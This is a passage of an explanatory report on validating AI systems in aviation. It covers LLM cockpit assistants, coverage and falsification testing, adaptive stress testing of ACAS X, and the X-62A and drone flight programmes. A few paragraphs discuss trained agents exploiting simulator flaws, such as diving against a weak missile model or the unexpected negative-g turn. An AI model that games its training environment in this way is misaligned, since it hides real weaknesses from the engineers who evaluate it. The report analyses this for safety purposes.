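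The largest of these flight trials used a better design. In *LeRAAT*, Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) had earlier connected a language model to a flight simulator at Stanford and given it live flight data, weather and aircraft documents. Stanford and the US Air Force Test Pilot School then tested an assistant that searches manuals during emergencies. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) reports that 24 pilots flew a Learjet through two scenarios, one with the assistant and one without. The team measured workload, decisions and how well pilots diagnosed ambiguous faults, and was still analysing the results in January 2026. How far the results can be trusted will depend largely on whether half the pilots had the assistant in each scenario. If all of them had it in the same one, an easier fault in that scenario could make the assistant seem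 more helpful than it was.

Testing the model without pilots is much cheaper and can catch some of the same errors. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) runs language models through emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit and compares their actions with that aircraft's handbook. The models sometimes left out steps on repeated runs, and sometimes followed general aviation knowledge where the aircraft required something different, which caused the wrong flap advice at Telluride. A developer could find and correct many such answers before a pilot saw them. The benchmark could not have predicted that nine of eleven pilots would stop asking questions, or that the other two would believe the answer.

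## Searching for scenarios nobody wrote down

Trials with human crews are too short to reveal rare mistakes, and testers cannot stage a mistake that nobody has thought of. Testers can run thousands of simulated flights without a human crew, and a computer can generate the scenarios, including ones no engineer would have written.

The simplest generator draws each scenario at random. It needs a probability for every wind, starting position and manoeuvre, so that common conditions come up more often than rare ones. For collision-avoidance systems, engineers take many of these probabilities from radar recordings. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes "encounter models" based on nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. One part of such a model generates the positions and speeds at which two aircraft start an encounter,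 and another generates their movements from one moment to the next. Researchers have also made a model for helicopter air ambulances, but those crews don't need to avoid hostile radar, as military crews may have to.

Random tests easily miss rare failures. If one scenario in 10,000 ends in failure, the chance that 10,000 independent tests all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. It takes about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Measuring its rate to within about 10% takes roughly a million tests, because that precision requires about 100 observed failures. For the rarest failures, the number of tests needed reaches billions, as did the number of flying hours. Engineers therefore try to choose tests that are more likely to reveal failures.

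### Covering the operational design domain

A system's operational design domain is the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. Engineers can divide each condition into ranges, called bins, and test every combination of bins, but ten conditions with five bins each would require about 9.8 million tests. A few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair of bins, but Remote Agent's pairwise tests could not reliably find a problem that depended on three values at once.

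*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) works out what full coverage would mean for VerticalCAS, the simplified system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its five inputs are the height difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice.

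| Step | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| Divide all five inputs into bins | 55,296,000 |
| Ignore the previous advice and keep the other aircraft level | 192,000 |
| Remove encounters that cannot become dangerous in the time left, and those in which the aircraft are moving apart | 76,416 |

The time limit follows from the aircraft's maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. An aircraft more than about 630 feet above or below the other with ten seconds left cannot get within 100 feet of it in time.

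The team then checked 1.97 million rows of data from its earlier simulations, which covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. The low figure is unsurprising because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. The list of the other 74,415 combinations is more useful, because engineers can turn them into new scenarios.

Stefani and colleagues maintain that their reductions discard nothing relevant to safety. That is convincing for the time limit, but less so for the rest. Most of the reduction came from fixing two inputs, and VerticalCAS uses one of them, the previous advice, to avoid switching back and forth between "climb" and "descend". Aircraft that are moving apart are safe only if the software doesn't order one of them to turn back, which a test should check. Stefani and colleagues also point out that a covered bin shows only that a test took place there, not that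 the software behaved correctly.

#### Matching the conditions of real flights

Tests can fill every bin and still not match the mix of real missions. If half of the casualty helicopter's missions are at night but only 5% of its tests are, coverage is still 100% because the day and night bins both contain tests. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this mismatch as the sum of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) over all bins, where *P* is the share of real missions in each bin and *Q* is the share of tests. In this example it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05), or about 0.83, while a perfect match would give zero.

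In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to data from VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, and failed any value of 0.5 or more. They also used Cramér's V, which measures the overall size of the mismatch and is less sensitive to empty bins.

| Input | Bins containing data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
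|---|---|---|---|
| Time until closest (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002, excellent | 0.001, excellent |
| Height difference | 90% | 1.04, fail | 0.17, good |
| Own vertical speed | 64% | 1.55, fail | 0.24, moderate |
| Direction of the other aircraft | 99% | 1.12, fail | 0.28, moderate |
| Difference in heading | 95% | 1.16, fail | 0.56, fail |

A standard chi-squared test was useless here because, with so much data, even trivial differences were statistically significant. It rejected even the almost perfect match in time until closest approach.

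The height data filled 90% of the bins, but most values were within 500 feet of zero. The target distribution was spread over 2,800 feet in each direction. This target was an assumption based on expert judgement, and Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too broad, because realistic encounters do cluster around small height differences. A "fail" can therefore mean either that the tests are unrepresentative or that the experts' assumption was wrong, and records of real flights are needed to tell which.

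### Steering towards a broken rule

Most combinations in a coverage list are harmless, so testing them all is a slow way to find failures. Falsification instead searches for any scenario that makes the system break a stated rule. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains how to guide the search with a score for how close each run came to breaking the rule. The method doesn't require knowledge of the software's internals, so it also suits neural networks that are too large to verify by proof.

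For collision avoidance, the usual rule is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Breaking it counts as a near mid-air collision, and Katz and colleagues report that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. To score a run, the software subtracts 500 from the horizontal distance and 100 from the vertical distance at each moment, takes the larger value, and keeps the lowest of these values from the whole run. A negative score means the aircraft broke the rule.

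| Run | Horizontal distance at the worst moment | Vertical distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 feet | 150 feet | 400 |
| 2 | 600 feet | 20 feet | 100 |
| 3 | 450 feet | 60 feet | −40 |

A pass-or-fail test would treat runs 1 and 2 alike, but the score shows that run 2 came closer to failure. The search makes a small change to run 2, such as starting one aircraft's turn two seconds later, and keeps the change if the score falls. It can get stuck when every small change raises the score, even though a very different scenario would fail. One remedy is simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change that raises the score so that the search can reach other scenarios.

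The choice of score also matters because horizontal distances are usually much larger than vertical ones and can dominate the result unless engineers rescale them. Even with a good score, the search may miss some failures because falsification tends to converge on a single one, such as the most severe (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024).

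A more basic problem is that some failures are too far-fetched to be useful. If the search controls the other aircraft, it can nearly always make that aircraft swerve into the first one at the last second. No collision-avoidance system could prevent that, so the designers learn very little from it.

### Finding the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable path to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search program that controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the pilots' manoeuvres, and learns by trial and reward. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so less likely disturbances earn less. At the end, it receives a bonus if the system failed; otherwise, it receives a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

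Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable path to failure has the highest total. For example, a failure that needs one 1-in-1,000 event scores higher than one that needs three separate 1-in-20 events, which have a combined probability of 1 in 8,000.

The team tested prototypes of ACAS X, which the FAA was developing to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners. The FAA supplied the prototypes as compiled programs, so the testers could not see or set their internal state. The search instead chose the seeds, the starting numbers for the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search could replay a promising scenario partway and then try a different continuation. It used most of its runs on continuations that had scored well and some on those it had rarely tried.

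#### What the search found in ACAS X

| Search | Starting encounters | Near mid-air collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X with two aircraft | 100 | In 18 encounters |
| ACAS X with three aircraft | 100 | In 25 encounters |
| ACAS X fails but TCAS doesn't | 2,700 | 28 paths, from 10 encounters |
| TCAS fails but ACAS X doesn't | 2,700 | 39 paths, from 22 encounters |

With the same computing time, random sampling of the two-aircraft encounters found no near-collisions. The encounters began in positions likely to cause trouble and the search steered them towards it, so 18 out of 100 is not a failure rate. In a separate set of almost six million simulated encounters, aircraft with ACAS X had a near-collision about 1.7 times in 10,000, compared with 2.2 for TCAS. The comparison of 28 paths with 39 also favours ACAS X, but it doesn't measure how much safer ACAS X is.

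Most of the two-aircraft failures had several causes. In one, each event would have been unremarkable on its own. The aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds between the advice to climb and the pilot's response, so the pilot started to climb from below the other aircraft. Both aircraft were also turning towards each other.

With three aircraft, the search found encounters in which ACAS X told all three to climb at the same rate, so they got closer horizontally without gaining vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it, but the search found it without any hint, which is good evidence that the method can find real design faults.

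In some other failures, one aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another just as they were about to pass. ACAS X could guard against this by warning earlier, but pilots would then get more unnecessary warnings on ordinary flights.

In one TCAS failure, two descending aircraft had started to move apart when the system's advice brought them back together. This failure is a reason to be cautious about dropping such encounters from a coverage list. Stefani and colleagues dropped them from theirs for VerticalCAS.

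The search also failed to find a near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether no near-collision was possible in those encounters or the search missed one.

### From failures to a failure rate

Knowing the most likely failure doesn't tell engineers how often the system will fail. Importance sampling estimates the rate by making dangerous conditions more common in the tests and then correcting for the change. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* in real operation and *q*(*x*) its probability in the tests, the estimated failure rate from *N* tests is

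(1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the tests that failed.

Suppose the casualty helicopter's planner chooses an unsafe route only when a strong downdraught and a late radar warning occur together. The two events are independent and each occurs in 1% of missions, so the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The engineers raise both probabilities to 50% in the tests, and about 250 of 1,000 tests then fail. To correct for the raised probabilities, they weight each failure by (0.01 × 0.01)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0004. The estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0004/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. The estimate's typical error is about 5%, and ordinary random sampling would need more than three million tests to be as accurate.

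The method can also badly underestimate the failure rate if there is a second fault that nobody suspects. Suppose dust on a sensor causes an unsafe route, but only when there is no downdraught and the warning is on time. Dust affects one mission in 1,000, both in the tests and in real life, so this fault raises the true failure rate to about 1 in 930. But only a quarter of the tests have neither a downdraught nor a late warning, so there is a 78% chance that 1,000 tests will miss the fault. The engineers would then still report about 1 in 10,000, with a misleadingly small margin of error. With 1,000 ordinary random tests, they would have had a 62% chance of finding the fault.

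Engineers can reduce this risk by also running some ordinary random tests, and Corso and colleagues describe ways to combine the two estimates. The best choice of *q* would generate only failures, each in proportion to its real probability, and would give an exact answer, but engineers would need to know the failure rate already to construct it, so they approximate it. The cross-entropy method does this in rounds, using the results of each round to shift the next one towards failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes a method intended to find examples of failures, the most likely failure and the overall failure rate from the same tests.

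### The pilot as part of the scenario

All these methods need a model of what people do. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, pilots manoeuvre at random, with probabilities taken from radar data, until they receive advice. They then continue as before for five seconds, or three if the advice changes an earlier instruction, and after that follow it perfectly. The surprising actions therefore come almost entirely from what the pilots were doing before they responded.

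Pilots in Lee and colleagues' model never reject advice from TCAS. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions instead of conflicting advice from TCAS. A search with this model could not have produced that accident. The model also leaves out the earlier alerts that tell pilots about nearby traffic, so it probably makes sudden turns towards other aircraft more common than they really are.

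The casualty helicopter needs a better pilot model because its software responds to what the pilot does. Testers have several options:

| How the simulated pilot acts | What this can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats recorded movements | Mistakes about movements that real pilots made | Reactions to the software |
| Moves at random, with frequencies from recordings | New combinations of familiar movements | The reasons for the movements |
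| Pursues goals and reacts to the displays | Misunderstandings that build up between pilot and software | Goals that nobody listed |
| Makes whatever movements the search chooses | The worst case within the aircraft's limits | Whether a person would ever fly that way |

A simulated pilot with goals is useful for testing intent inference because the tester sets the pilot's intention and so knows it for certain. But the simulated pilot's goals should not come from the intent model's list of plans, so a separate team should write the pilot model. Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford engineer who worked on both ACAS X and adaptive stress testing, raised a similar concern at an AIAA conference. According to Aerospace America, he said that the engineers who develop a system should not necessarily be responsible for all of its validation.

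A search also needs a useful score. Suppose the rule is that the obstacle map must stay visible while the pilot is avoiding a wire. If the score records only whether the map disappeared, every successful run looks the same and the search has nothing to follow. If the software replaces the map once it is 95% sure that the crew is evading a threat, a better score is the gap between 95% and the highest probability it reached. With made-up numbers, the search might go like this:

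| Run | What the simulated pilot does | Highest probability of evasion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees the wire early and climbs gently | 30% | 65 points |
| 2 | Sees it late and banks hard | 70% | 25 points |
| 3 | Banks hard two seconds after a radar warning | 88% | 7 points |
| 4 | Does the same, then drops behind a ridge | 96% | −1 point, so the map disappears |

The pilot in run 4 does nothing strange, but a tester might never have thought of that sequence. The simulation should continue after the map disappears, because the pilot's reaction may correct the mistake or reinforce it.

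Adaptive stress testing would also need a probability for each action. Engineers can use radar recordings to estimate how often pilots turn sharply, but not how often a tired pilot misreads a display or two pilots disagree about the route. They will have to guess some of these probabilities, so they should repeat the search with different guesses. If a failure remains among the most likely whether pilots reject good advice once in 100 times or once in 10,000, the exact figure matters little. If its rank changes greatly, the engineers need better data about pilots before they can dismiss the failure.

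### Failures the simulator cannot produce

The main objection to all these methods is that a search can find only failures the simulator can produce. If the simulated valley contains no power lines, no search will discover that the helicopter hits them. The simulator may also produce failures that could never happen in reality, though engineers can often recognise those by examining the run.

One reply is that a new failure can arise from familiar events. The ACAS X near-collisions came from turns, climbs and delays that were already in the simulator, but nobody had written down their combination and timing. This answers the objection for a large class of failures, but not for those that involve something missing from the simulator, such as the power line.

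A search can also miss failures that its rules don't cover. In January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., and Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended. A search for departures from TCAS's design would not have counted that encounter as a failure, but a search for near-collisions would have. Engineers should therefore include rules about what must not happen to the aircraft as well as what the software must do.

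Another reply is to correct the simulator with evidence from real flights. The developers of the airliner version of ACAS X flew 279 scripted encounters, used the data to improve and check their simulation tools, and found several performance problems. Line pilots later flew with the system for nine months across the United States, and these unscripted flights showed that the traffic alerts and aircraft tracking needed changes. TCAS and ACAS X also broadcast a report whenever they issue an instruction to manoeuvre, so researchers can keep looking for surprises once the systems are in service.

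This is strong evidence for the ordinary parts of the simulator but weaker evidence for the dangerous parts, because the scripted flights had to keep the aircraft safely apart at all times. An intent model would also be harder to monitor, since the software can broadcast what it inferred but not what the pilot wanted.

#### Measuring whether the model still fits

Engineers can also measure whether their model fits a new environment. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) developed a method to do this for systems that estimate their position from camera images, described in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They tried it on two small simulations. In one, a vehicle had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, and the simulation added random errors to its estimate of the target's position instead of using a camera. The other was a standard exercise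 in which a car climbs a hill, using a neural network to estimate its position from noisy images.

In the first simulation, the team divided the area into 576 squares and collected 200 estimates in each. From these it calculated a range of plausible probabilities for each size of error. For example, if 20 of the 200 estimates were wrong by a certain amount, an ordinary 95% interval for the probability of that error would be about 6% to 15%. A model checker then considered every path through the squares and calculated a minimum chance of success, using the least favourable probabilities within these ranges.

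When the vehicle moves to a new environment, the team collects new estimates and calculates how likely the true error probabilities are to still lie within the original ranges. This gives a level of confidence that the old model still applies and a minimum chance of success if it does. In the main comparison, that minimum was 58%.

| Environment | Runs that succeeded | Confidence that the model still applies |
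|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, four sets of data | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Estimates consistently off by 2.45 to 3 units, ten sets | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0% |

The method separated the two groups perfectly, but these were easy cases. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not be certain whether those environments were outside the model. They also report the median confidence across the squares, which can hide a few squares where the model is badly wrong. For the helicopter, one of those squares could be the part of the valley with the power line.

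The guaranteed figure also depends on how finely engineers divide the area. In a separate test, halving the width of the squares raised the guaranteed chance of success for the same vehicle from 3.6% to 99.98%. Smaller squares make the model larger, and even the model of the hill-climbing car, which tracks only position and speed, has about 23,000 transitions. A model of the helicopter would have to include its height, heading, speed and fuel, the radar, and what the pilot is trying to do.

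## Moving from simulation to flight

Engineers can correct a simulator only by comparing it with something outside it, so at some point the software has to fly. They seldom go straight there. A staged build-up replaces simulated parts with real ones a few at a time, so that when something goes wrong, the cause is probably among the parts that have just become real. For the casualty helicopter, the stages might look like this:

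| Stage | What is real | A fault that could first appear here |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | The decision software | The planner picks a valley with no way out |
| High-fidelity simulation | The same software, often with a pilot in a mock cockpit | The route needs a turn that a fully loaded helicopter can't make |
| Hardware in the loop | The aircraft's own computers and data links, fed with simulated sensor readings | New routes arrive two seconds late because the aircraft's computer is slower |
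| Flight with a safety pilot and simulated threats | The aircraft, the air and the crew | Turbulence behind a ridge pushes the helicopter off its route |
| Flight with real sensors and other aircraft | Nearly everything except the weapons | The receiver mistakes an echo off the valley wall for a second radar |

Most testing happens in the early stages because they are much cheaper. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) mentions billions of simulated missions for Have Remy, a missile-evasion project that then made about half a dozen flights. But every simulated mission shares the simulator's errors, so if the simulated aircraft rolls faster than the real one, even a billion runs will not reveal it.

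Teams also need a rule for deciding which software moves to the next stage. Two US military programmes trained "agents", programs that learn to fly through simulated practice, and chose them for flight in different ways. In Air Combat Evolution, the agents flew only after simulations showed that they were routinely safe. In Have Remy, the highest-scoring agents moved up. Unlike a safety threshold, a ranking always advances some agents, even if none are safe. Ranking can also favour agents that exploit a mistake in the simulator. If the simulated missile loses track of a diving target too easily, the agents that dive most will score best, and a more detailed simulator won't reveal the mistake if it uses the same missile model.

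### Domain randomisation

Suppose an agent practises in a simulator where the aircraft starts to roll 0.1 seconds after a command, but the real aircraft takes 0.2 seconds. At a roll rate of 180 degrees per second, the real aircraft's bank angle lags 18 degrees behind the simulated one. An agent that has practised only with the shorter delay may have learned an escape manoeuvre timed too tightly to work in the real aircraft.

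Domain randomisation is a way to prepare for such differences by giving each training mission different values for properties such as delay, weight and wind. The agent has to find manoeuvres that work across the whole range, or adjust to how the aircraft responds. James Wang, a flight test engineer on Have Remy, told Aerospace America that the team hoped the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the variations used in training.

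The more properties engineers randomise, the less likely it is that every range includes the true value. If they randomise 20 independent properties, and each range has a 95% chance of including the true value, the chance that all 20 do is 36%. A true value slightly outside its range may do no harm. Engineers can widen the ranges, but an agent that must allow for a very slow aircraft will probably fly the actual one less well than an agent trained for it. Wider ranges also don't account for effects the simulator leaves out.

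Before flight, testers can check the margin by running the trained agent with values outside its training ranges. If the agent works with delays of up to 0.3 seconds but fails at 0.32, they should measure the real delay carefully.

### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA began Air Combat Evolution in 2019, with dogfighting as its test problem. The first stage, the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, was entirely simulated. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), agents flew a detailed model of an F-16 against DARPA's own agents, one another and expert human pilots. The winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot.

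Agents kept beating people in the programme's later simulations, but those simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports. Some of the simulated wins may therefore have relied on manoeuvres that would have damaged a real aircraft. The team added rules against overloading the airframe before the agents flew.

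DARPA had planned to fly small-scale aircraft next, but the X-62A let it skip that stage and save a year or more. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft, with a safety pilot in the back seat. In December 2022, AI agents from four developers flew it with simulated weapons against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions no major problems, but it does note "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

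Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how pilots found in live flights that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance. Engineers built the rule into the training, and the company says later flights were safer and more precise. In the terms used earlier, this was a validation problem, because the training had left out something the pilots knew about a good approach.

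In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then tried offensive ones, and finally flew the two aircraft nose to nose, as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, which would have left a safety pilot very little time to use the switch that disconnects the agent. The safety pilots never had to use it in these fights.

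#### Changing the software between flights

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight, though the average doesn't show how often the team made changes. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which was testing its own agents on the same aircraft, says its team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours, and could swap in a different agent within minutes.

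The ordinary process could not clear changes on that scale in hours, because someone would have to trace, review and test each one. The Test Pilot School instead relied on protections that didn't depend on the agent. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The school left this system unchanged throughout. In Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023), Chris Cotting, the school's research director, explained that the parked X-62A acts as its own simulator, so engineers could also try new software on the ground.

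Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, therefore called every one of these flights "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. The Debrief quotes the school's commandant, James Valpiani, as saying the aircraft's safety features let the team take "elevated technical risk". The two descriptions are compatible because an agent might well fly badly but was unlikely to break the aircraft.

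This is a sensible way to clear an experiment, but the clearance provides little evidence about the agent, because an agent that moved the controls at random could have flown under much the same protection. The clearance also would not apply to a drone or an ordinary F-16 without the safety trips.

The X-62A may also have made the step from simulation to flight easier than another aircraft would have. Cotting said that the X-62A imitates a simulated F-16 even in tests of the F-16, because individual F-16s differ slightly. In the 2022 flights, the agents were therefore controlling a real aircraft whose software made it behave more like a simulated one.

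DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, declined to say who won the dogfights and told Breaking Defense (2024) that the question missed the nuance of the testing. He was right as far as safety is concerned, but an air force choosing an agent would also need to know whether it wins, and that information is not public.

### Have Remy

Have Remy was a 2025 student project at the Test Pilot School, run with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) covered its public disclosure that February and traces the name to the rat in the film *Ratatouille* who steers a chef from under his hat. The project aimed to find out whether agents trained in simple, randomised simulations could fly a real aircraft much as they had in simulation.

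Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents to evade missiles. The best moved from low- to medium- to high-fidelity simulation. In the high-fidelity simulation, the students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in the air. At least five agents flew on the X-62A, in about half a dozen flights that autumn.

The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the aircraft against a simulated missile. The crew took back control once the agent evaded the missile, was hit, or exceeded the safety limits. They could then set up another run. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points, or roughly 17 per flight.

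Most of the manoeuvres looked familiar, such as weaving, or rolling upside down and pulling. The participants judged the project by whether the behaviour carried over from simulation to flight, not by how many missiles the agents evaded, because some scenarios were impossible to survive. All three participants whom Aerospace America interviewed agreed that it did carry over. This is good evidence that nothing went badly wrong in the transfer, but a published comparison of the simulated and flown paths would be much stronger evidence.

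The number of runs is also far too small to establish reliability. Even if all 100 had gone perfectly, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3% per run. Dividing the runs equally among five agents leaves 20 each and raises the upper bound for each agent to about 14%. A fighter crew might accept that risk with a missile approaching, since the alternative could be worse, but it is far above the one-in-a-billion figures that civil regulators use.

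#### The negative-g turn

On one run, Wang expected the agent to turn left by banking left and pulling, as a pilot would, but it banked right and pushed the nose away. The crew floated out of their seats as the aircraft swung round the outside of the turn and dived.

Lift normally points out of the top of the aircraft, so a pilot turns left by rolling left and pulling. Pushing hard enough makes lift point out of the bottom. Suppose the aircraft banks 60 degrees to the right and pushes until its wings produce one g of lift in that direction. The force points left and down, exactly as it would if the aircraft had rolled 120 degrees to the left and pulled one g. At 180 degrees per second, the agent's roll takes a third of a second and the pilot's takes two-thirds. The crew would hang from their straps during the agent's maneuver but sit normally during the pilot's. People and airframes tolerate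 much less negative g than positive g, so the shortcut works only for fairly gentle turns.

Whether this was a failure depends on the agent's requirements. If the requirement was to evade the missile within the aircraft's limits, nothing in Wang's account suggests that the agent violated it. With people aboard, though, that requirement was incomplete. A floating, disoriented pilot may be slow to take over, and anything loose in the cockpit becomes a hazard. The team could penalise negative g during training, but the agent would then also lose the option in uncrewed aircraft, where nobody would be uncomfortable. OJ Sanchez, who ran Skunk Works at the time, told Defense One that both crewed and uncrewed aircraft could use the technology. The two may therefore need different requirements.

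For an uncrewed aircraft, the turn could be a valid solution that human pilots avoid for reasons that apply only with a pilot on board, or it could exploit a flaw in the simulated missile. The flights could not settle this because they also used a simulated missile. Engineers would have to replay the manoeuvre against a better missile model, preferably one the agent had never trained with. Until then, the turn is best treated as evidence of a missing requirement for crewed aircraft and as an unproven tactic for uncrewed ones.

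### Correcting the simulator

Flight results are most useful when engineers can explain why they differ from the simulation. Suppose the simulator predicts that the aircraft will roll 90 degrees in 0.5 seconds, but in flight it takes 0.7. The real aircraft might respond 0.2 seconds later than the simulated one, or it might roll at 129 degrees per second instead of 180. Engineers can distinguish the two by also testing a 180-degree roll, which would take 1.2 seconds with the extra delay and 1.4 seconds at the lower roll rate.

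Once the engineers have found the cause, they correct the simulator, check that it reproduces the flight, and retrain or retest the agent. They should also leave some flights out of the correction and check whether the simulator predicts them. With enough adjustable parameters, they could tune the simulator to match any flight without making it better at predicting the next one.

Lockheed Martin says its engineers recreated the agents' flight behaviour in simulation during Have Remy, and could develop and test updates within hours. The project also tried out software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. The Aviationist notes that the company's statement doesn't make clear whether the team repeated this process or went through it only once. Repetition would matter because the best sign that a correction worked is a smaller gap between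 simulation and flight on the next flight.

Tests with L-29 jet trainers offer a little evidence of that kind. Aerospace Testing International describes how Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa first flew one agent-controlled jet against a virtual opponent in 2024, then two jets working together. Lockheed Martin says simulation matched flight better in the second test, though it gives no figures. In the third test, a person in another aircraft assigned targets through a touchscreen and the agents did the flying. Gabe Beard, the company's programme manager, says confidence that simulation matches flight is important because live tests cannot cover every possible use, such as destroying a bridge.

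#### Replacing simulated targets with real sensors

An agent that receives its target's position from a simulation never has to handle a sensor losing the target. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, listed this among the limits of the X-62A work at the time, along with the lack of uncooperative opponents.

The Test Pilot School dealt with the first limit in April 2026, in a programme called HAVE HEAT. Agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. The programme improved on Have Remy because errors in the sensor data could now affect the flying. Neither account mentions whether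 the T-38 tried to escape, so the second limit may still apply.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Every test aircraft described so far carried a person who could take over, but the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, have nobody aboard. The programme's two leading prototypes are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Each has two main layers of software. The flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, keeps the aircraft flying, and the mission autonomy commands its manoeuvres.

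The published tests follow a build-up of their own:

| Date | Test |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The YFQ-42A makes its first flight |
| February 2026 | An operator on the ground sends mission-level commands to a YFQ-42A for more than four hours |
| By early 2026 | A YFQ-44A switches between two companies' mission software in one flight |
| October 2026 | An F-22 pilot gives a YFQ-44A broad instructions, and its software works out the manoeuvres |
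| October 2026 | Several of the drones fly in formation and practise tactics against distant aircraft |

Taylor describes the four-hour flight in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, and Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* describes the software switch. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* covers the F-22 test, and Stassis (2026) covers the formation flight in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. All four reports show that the software can do a task at least once, but none gives a failure rate.

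#### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that the autopilot is separate from the mission software, so the "AI pilot" was not at fault.

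Even extensive simulation can miss an error like this. If the autopilot and the simulator both use the same wrong figure for the aircraft's weight, the error won't show until the first real take-off at a different weight. There is no public account of whether that happened here, but weighing the aircraft and checking the figure in both programs is a simple precaution.

In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble), the company's president, David Alexander, compared the new autopilot with the one on its slower drones. The older autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours, and the new one, designed for hard manoeuvring, had made about 43 flights. With one crash in 43 flights, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about one in nine flights. Without the crash, it would still have been about one in 14. The older autopilot's record is little help in estimating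 the new one's crash rate, because it comes from different software on aircraft that manoeuvre much more gently.

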